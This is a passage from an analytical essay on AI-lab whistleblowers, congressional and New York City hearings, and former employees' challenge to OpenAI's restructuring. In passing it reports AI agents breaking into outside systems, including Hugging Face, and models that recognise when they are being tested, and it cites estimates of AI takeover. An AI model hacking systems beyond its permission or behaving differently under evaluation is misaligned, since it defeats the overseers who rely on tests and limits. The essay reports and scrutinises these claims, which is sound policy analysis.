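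### William Saunders's testimony to the Senate

While Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, Saunders testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024. He had spent three years at OpenAI on what became Leike's superalignment team before resigning in February 2024. The Senate published his prepared text as *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024).

His strongest evidence was about security, which he had seen firsthand. He said that for "long periods of time", weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get around access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had done so, and gave no dates or technical details that an outsider could check. He also said the superalignment team had to "figure it out as we went along", and that its leaders resigned after struggling to get resources.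 That fits Leike's complaint about computing power, although Saunders left three months before Leike.

Saunders said OpenAI had pioneered some tests for dangerous capabilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", though he gave no examples in the written text. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, gave two at the same hearing, according to Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*. One was Microsoft's unapproved release of GPT-4 in India, which she said reached tens of thousands of users, and the other was the hurried launch of GPT-4o the day before a Google event. Toner was more cautious than Saunders about what this proved. When Senator Josh Hawley read out Sam Altman's earlier description of OpenAI's extensive testing, she said the company could accurately be described that way, but she questioned how much testing was enough and who decided.

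Saunders said that o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He called this the first step towards biological weapons risk from an AI system. It is a much more limited capability than helping a novice or designing a new pathogen, which he listed among the future dangers of AGI. He had left OpenAI seven months before the announcement, so he must have relied on what the company had published or what others told him.

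Saunders said AGI was "plausible" in as little as three years, which is weaker than predicting it would arrive by then. He cited o1's progress in a computer science competition he had trained for years to enter at school. The previous system had failed to qualify, but o1 won a gold medal and beat his own result. The three years end in September 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast, but it looks much less extravagant than it did in 2024. In July 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed a statement that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Saunders also warned that AGI might carry out cyberattacks on its own. AI agents from several developers broke into outside systems in 2026, sooner than he had suggested.

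He asked Congress for a clear point of contact for insiders, legal protection for whistleblowers, and independent testing before and after release, with the results shared. He also supported an independent oversight body and transparency rules like those in a framework by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal. That framework, which Congress did not enact, would also have required developers of high-risk AI to get licences. Two years later, an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council as Local Governments Take Up* (2026), still described Congress as inactive on AI.

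### "Pacing the Frontier"

Toner had told the senators that people at several companies were saying something like "please help us slow down". In July 2026, more than a thousand AI company staff made a similar appeal in writing. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, 28 July, and the list on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) later reached 1,171.

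The signatories worried that automated AI research could improve AI systems faster than people could learn to understand or control them. Every company and country was under pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and nobody had the means to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

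The statement's signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety. Leike and Olah, who had backed SB 1047, also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

An OpenAI researcher who supported SB 1047 in 2024 contradicted the company's lobbyists, while one who signed "Pacing the Frontier" agreed with the company's stated policy and its chief scientist. Signing the paper took less courage, and outsiders learn less from it about disagreement inside the lab, since some people may sign because their managers have. SB 1047 would have imposed audits and legal liability on the companies, whereas "Pacing the Frontier" asked a government to help develop tools that might later constrain all of them equally. A company that fears losing its lead if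 it slows down alone has good reason to want such shared constraints.

The executives' signatures are still useful evidence because it is easier for a lawmaker to dismiss one departing researcher as disgruntled or badly informed than to dismiss the people who run the research. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Doing that work would be a better test of the companies' commitment than their endorsements.

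### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". When Axios' *Scoop* interviewed him, it reported that the post had over 115 million views.

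Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his equity would have begun to vest, which makes it hard to call his warning an attempt to raise the company's valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had been willing to lose equity he had already earned.

He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually "have to cut corners", and that models were becoming harder to oversee. He said models that recognise when someone is testing them had become "just a daily fact" of the work. The post was therefore mostly a public account of what lab staff believe, and did not expose misconduct.

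Colleagues quickly confirmed that part. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, called Coxon "correct" and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another current employee, wrote that it could happen in the next few years. Their agreement is good evidence that serious researchers at Anthropic hold this view, but much weaker evidence that the view is right, because they share much of their information and many of their assumptions.

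Neither company disputed the general danger. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him". PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reported his belief that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk". The day after the post, OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). It had also asked for federal rules in 2024, when it cited the need for them as its reason for opposing California's.

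### The response in Washington

BNN Bloomberg described a broader political reaction than earlier warnings from lab staff had received. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action but disagreed on what to do. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) listed the proposals. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill to make developers build a human-operated "kill switch" into AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said he was working on catastrophic risks with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

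Congressional leaders showed little urgency. The House had four more days in session before the November elections, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote only on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027.

Some politicians rejected the warnings. A senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still wanted Congress to understand AI better and supported a select committee. President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and in late September he signed an agreement that largely leaves the companies to police themselves.

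Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" in a letter on 5 October, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno asked how Amodei could invite Americans to invest their savings in a product that he warned might lead to their extinction. Amodei owes investors an answer. But selling a product while warning about it doesn't show that the warning is false, and the criticism hardly applies to Coxon, who had left the company and given up his shares.

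### The New York City hearing

On the day of Moreno's letter, New York's City Council questioned former lab employees and company representatives at a single hearing. Its speaker, Julie Menin, had invited whistleblowers because they "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Coxon came voluntarily. Kokotajlo and former Google DeepMind employee Alex Turner testified remotely under subpoena (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*).

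Coxon now called it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", while Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. These are personal judgements that the council had no way to check. The witnesses also made claims about the labs that an investigator with access to company records could test. Coxon said that AI writes most of the code at the labs and that staff no longer check it very carefully. Kokotajlo said OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Turner said he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. He said Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them.

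OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent representatives, the first three after Menin's office warned it might subpoena them. When Menin asked each of them to quantify the worst-case risk, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said the exact figure did not matter, because even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe was not "remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best". That seems harsh, since Dwyer also said that companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. It would have been more useful to ask who should judge whether OpenAI had made that case.

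The council was considering ten bills. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) described Menin's bill, which would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation. The bill would not have helped Coxon, whose complaint was that the dangerous conduct is legal. Other bills would let people harmed by AI systems sue developers in some circumstances, and require third-party validation of some systems before anyone deploys them in the city.

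At the time of the hearing, Congress had enacted none of the federal proposals. The main American laws on the safety of the most advanced models came from California, New York and Illinois, and all three predate Coxon's post. Five days before the post, the sponsors of these laws issued a joint statement, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), in which they called that summer's reports of AI agents hacking real companies "a warning shot to us all".

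## Former employees against OpenAI's restructuring

While Congress debated new laws, former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge and two state attorneys general to apply existing charity law to OpenAI. It was legally a charity, so it had to keep to the purpose for which it had raised its money.

### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. According to OpenAI (2024), the lab raised $137 million in cash donations, but by 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. It therefore created a for-profit company that could take investors' money, and put the nonprofit's board in control of it. The company capped what investors and employees could earn. With a cap of ten times the investment, for example, someone who invested $1 million could receive at most $10 million, and the nonprofit would get anything above that.

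The nonprofit's directors owed a legal duty to its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, not to the investors. In November 2023, they used their power to dismiss Altman, but he returned within days with help from Microsoft and a revolt by employees. The newsletter Obsolete reports that investors then began pressing OpenAI to give up governance by the nonprofit's board.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors have to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would give up control, receive shares, and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed more money than it had imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares.

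Suppose OpenAI had finished a very profitable model and its safety staff wanted another year of tests. Under the old structure, the nonprofit's board could order the delay without considering the cost to investors. The directors of a public benefit corporation would have to weigh that cost, and only shareholders could sue them for striking the wrong balance.

Former staff also worried that shareholders would have little reason to let OpenAI keep a promise in its Charter, the company's published statement of principles. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival came close to building AGI first. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, feared that a well-funded nonprofit would leave the PBC too free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former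 executives* (2024). Jan Leike wrote that the plan was "not what I signed up for".

### The brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to accept an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop the restructuring. An amicus brief, or "friend of the court" brief, offers the judge information or arguments from someone outside the lawsuit, and the judge can decline to accept it. Musk, who cofounded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI, argued that he had donated $44 million on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit.

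Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the twelve former employees. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, who had all signed the Right to Warn letter. Any of the twelve who had signed OpenAI's old exit agreement had promised not to criticise the company, and could speak only because OpenAI had since released them from that promise.

According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them and betrayed the nonprofit*, the former employees argued that OpenAI's mission depended on the nonprofit's control, because shareholders in charge of the company would want it to "race ahead to catch up", perhaps cutting corners on safety. They also argued that OpenAI had used the nonprofit structure to recruit people who worried about AI risk, some of whom turned down Google or Anthropic to join. Lessig wrote that abandoning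 that structure would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", NBC San Diego reported.

The former employees could describe firsthand what drew them to OpenAI, whereas anyone could have made the argument about shareholders. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA Law School, told Obsolete that emails released through Musk's lawsuit supported their account. In her reading, the founders' reasoning "really was driven by recruiting needs".

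In a three-page declaration filed with the brief, Todor Markov accused Altman of lying about the exit agreements. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, quotes Markov calling Altman "a person of low integrity". Markov inferred that Altman was probably also lying about the Charter, which he called a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff. That inference goes well beyond the dispute over the exit agreements, since OpenAI's leaders could have written the Charter sincerely and found it inconvenient once they needed hundreds of billions of dollars.

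Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the former employees' brief, finding that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues. She was ruling on motions to dismiss, where a judge generally asks whether the plaintiff's allegations would amount to a valid legal claim if they were true. She did not reject the former employees' account of what OpenAI had told them. The same court had earlier accepted a brief from Encode, an AI policy group, when Musk sought an immediate order against the restructuring. The former employees may simply have filed too late to address that request.

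### The letter to the attorneys general

The following week, more than 30 people and organisations wrote to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Their open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), lists ten former OpenAI employees, although Fortune counted nine. Five of the ten had also joined the brief. Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and several law professors signed too.

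Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that he worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created". Nisan Stiennon, another former employee, said OpenAI "may one day build technology that could get us all killed", according to NBC DFW.

Attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware each already had the power to go to court to block the restructuring. California law makes its attorney general responsible for supervising charities that hold assets in the state and ensuring that they follow their founding documents. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity.

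The signatories first asked the attorneys general to investigate, and supplied 13 questions. One was why safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in May 2023 had become obstacles by September 2024. They then asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring, preserve six safeguards, and give the nonprofit's board the independence, staff and information to stand up to management.

OpenAI's best argument for restructuring was that it could not influence how AGI turned out if it fell behind for lack of money. The signatories replied that OpenAI winning the race benefits humanity only if it is a better winner than its competitors, and that its duty to the public was the main thing that set it apart from them. They also doubted that any price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling its control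 of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

The comparison holds if the nonprofit would have used its control. It is weaker if OpenAI could not have stayed at the frontier under the old terms, and the signatories did not show that investors would keep putting in money for capped returns. But they noticed that investors' dislike of the caps was only a reason to change the caps, and that OpenAI's reasoning did not explain why the nonprofit also had to give up control.

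### Were the critics helping rivals?

In response to the brief, OpenAI told Goldman that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. This did not address the former employees' complaint that the nonprofit would continue to exist but lose control of the company. OpenAI also said it was adopting the same structure as xAI and Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work".

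Markov worked at Anthropic, which stood to gain from trouble at OpenAI, but a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, and he told Goldman that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. Kokotajlo was running his own forecasting group. Markov insisted that the brief had "nothing to do with Elon Musk". That may be true of his motives, but the twelve had offered arguments that would help Musk's case.

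In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers made a broader accusation, claiming that legal arguments against the restructuring "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall", according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. They were answering a coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups that had separately objected to the plan. The Not for Private Gain group replied anyway that none of its signatories worked for an OpenAI competitor and that it had taken no money from any competitor, including Musk. Markov joined the brief but did not sign the group's letter, so his involvement does not contradict its statement about signatories.

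### What OpenAI agreed to

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI (2025) attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The company would still become a PBC and remove its profit caps. This supported the letter's point that OpenAI could offer investors ordinary shares without ending nonprofit control. A less flattering explanation is that the control had become weak enough for investors to tolerate. The finance chief of SoftBank, a large investor, said "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective.

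The attorneys general negotiated for almost six more months. In late October they agreed not to oppose the restructuring, on conditions set out by the California Attorney General (2025) and in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). These conditions only partly met some of the letter's six demands and did not meet two others.

| What the letter asked for | What OpenAI agreed to |
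|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders owe a legal duty to the mission | Partly. The nonprofit's directors do. The PBC's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security. |
| Profit and winning the race come second to the mission | Partly. This holds for safety and security decisions, but not for other business such as lobbying. |
| Attorneys general, directors and others with a special interest can enforce the duty | Partly. The attorneys general can enforce their agreements and the nonprofit directors' duties. |
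| Investors' profits stay capped, and the nonprofit gets the rest | No. The nonprofit received 26 percent of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, and a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years. |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing and assist a safer project | Partly. The PBC adopted the Charter, but did not write this promise into its certificate of incorporation. |
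| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No. |

The terms also let the nonprofit's safety and security committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Zico Kolter chairs the committee and can attend the PBC's board meetings but does not sit on its board. The committee already had this power, and the attorneys general preserved it. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have lost this veto.

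The terms only partly met the letter's demands for a stronger board. The PBC must have a majority of independent directors, but its own board decides who counts as independent. It must provide the nonprofit with reasonable staff and resources free of charge, and publish a report on its mission every year. Its executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The letter had also asked for the removal of any director found to have compromised the integrity of the board's decision to restructure, but the terms did not provide for this.

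Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the restructuring "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission. The group's main worry was that every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. The nonprofit can appoint and dismiss the PBC's directors, but this power means little if the same people sit on both boards. The terms require a second nonprofit-only director within a year. The group also pointed out that the right to extra shares rewards the nonprofit for rapid growth, which could bias its safety committee against delaying a release.

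The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The board did try in 2023, when it dismissed Altman. His quick return supports Weissman's view better than the claim that the nonprofit never tried.

### Musk's trial and the question of credit

In April 2026, weeks before Musk's case came to trial, OpenAI's Jason Kwon also appealed to the two attorneys general. He asked them to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). A jury rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit in May, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The restructuring had by then been complete for almost seven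 months, and the verdict left the attorneys general's terms in place. The former employees' attempt to influence OpenAI through the court had failed, since the judge refused their brief and Musk, whose side they supported, lost.

They more plausibly influenced the attorneys general, but other people were pressing the same officials. Jennings opened her review in October 2024, six months before the letter. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his investigation had lasted a year and a half, so it also began well before the letter. The California coalition first asked him to act in January 2025. Musk's lawsuit gave OpenAI another reason to compromise. The company changed its plan less than three weeks after receiving the letter, but the Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, which had gone on for months.

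The former employees may have had more effect on the safety terms than on the decision to keep nonprofit control. The California coalition had focused on the value of OpenAI's charitable assets and the nonprofit's independence from commercial interests. The letter's signatories explained why control over AGI mattered more than any sale price. However, Jennings's office says that putting the safety mission first was one of its aims from the start.

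Two of the final terms resemble proposals that Not for Private Gain made in a second letter on 12 May 2025. One was that the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors, a power OpenAI's lawyers confirmed three days later. However, the group's own statement cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had considered such powers in February, possibly to fend off a takeover by Musk, which weakens the connection to the letter. The other proposal was to write the mission's priority over profit into the PBC's certificate of incorporation. The attorneys general required this in October, but only for safety and security. This is the clearest sign that the group affected the outcome, but the credit belongs to its lawyers as well as to former OpenAI staff. Of the four people who signed its November statement, only Hedley had worked at the company.
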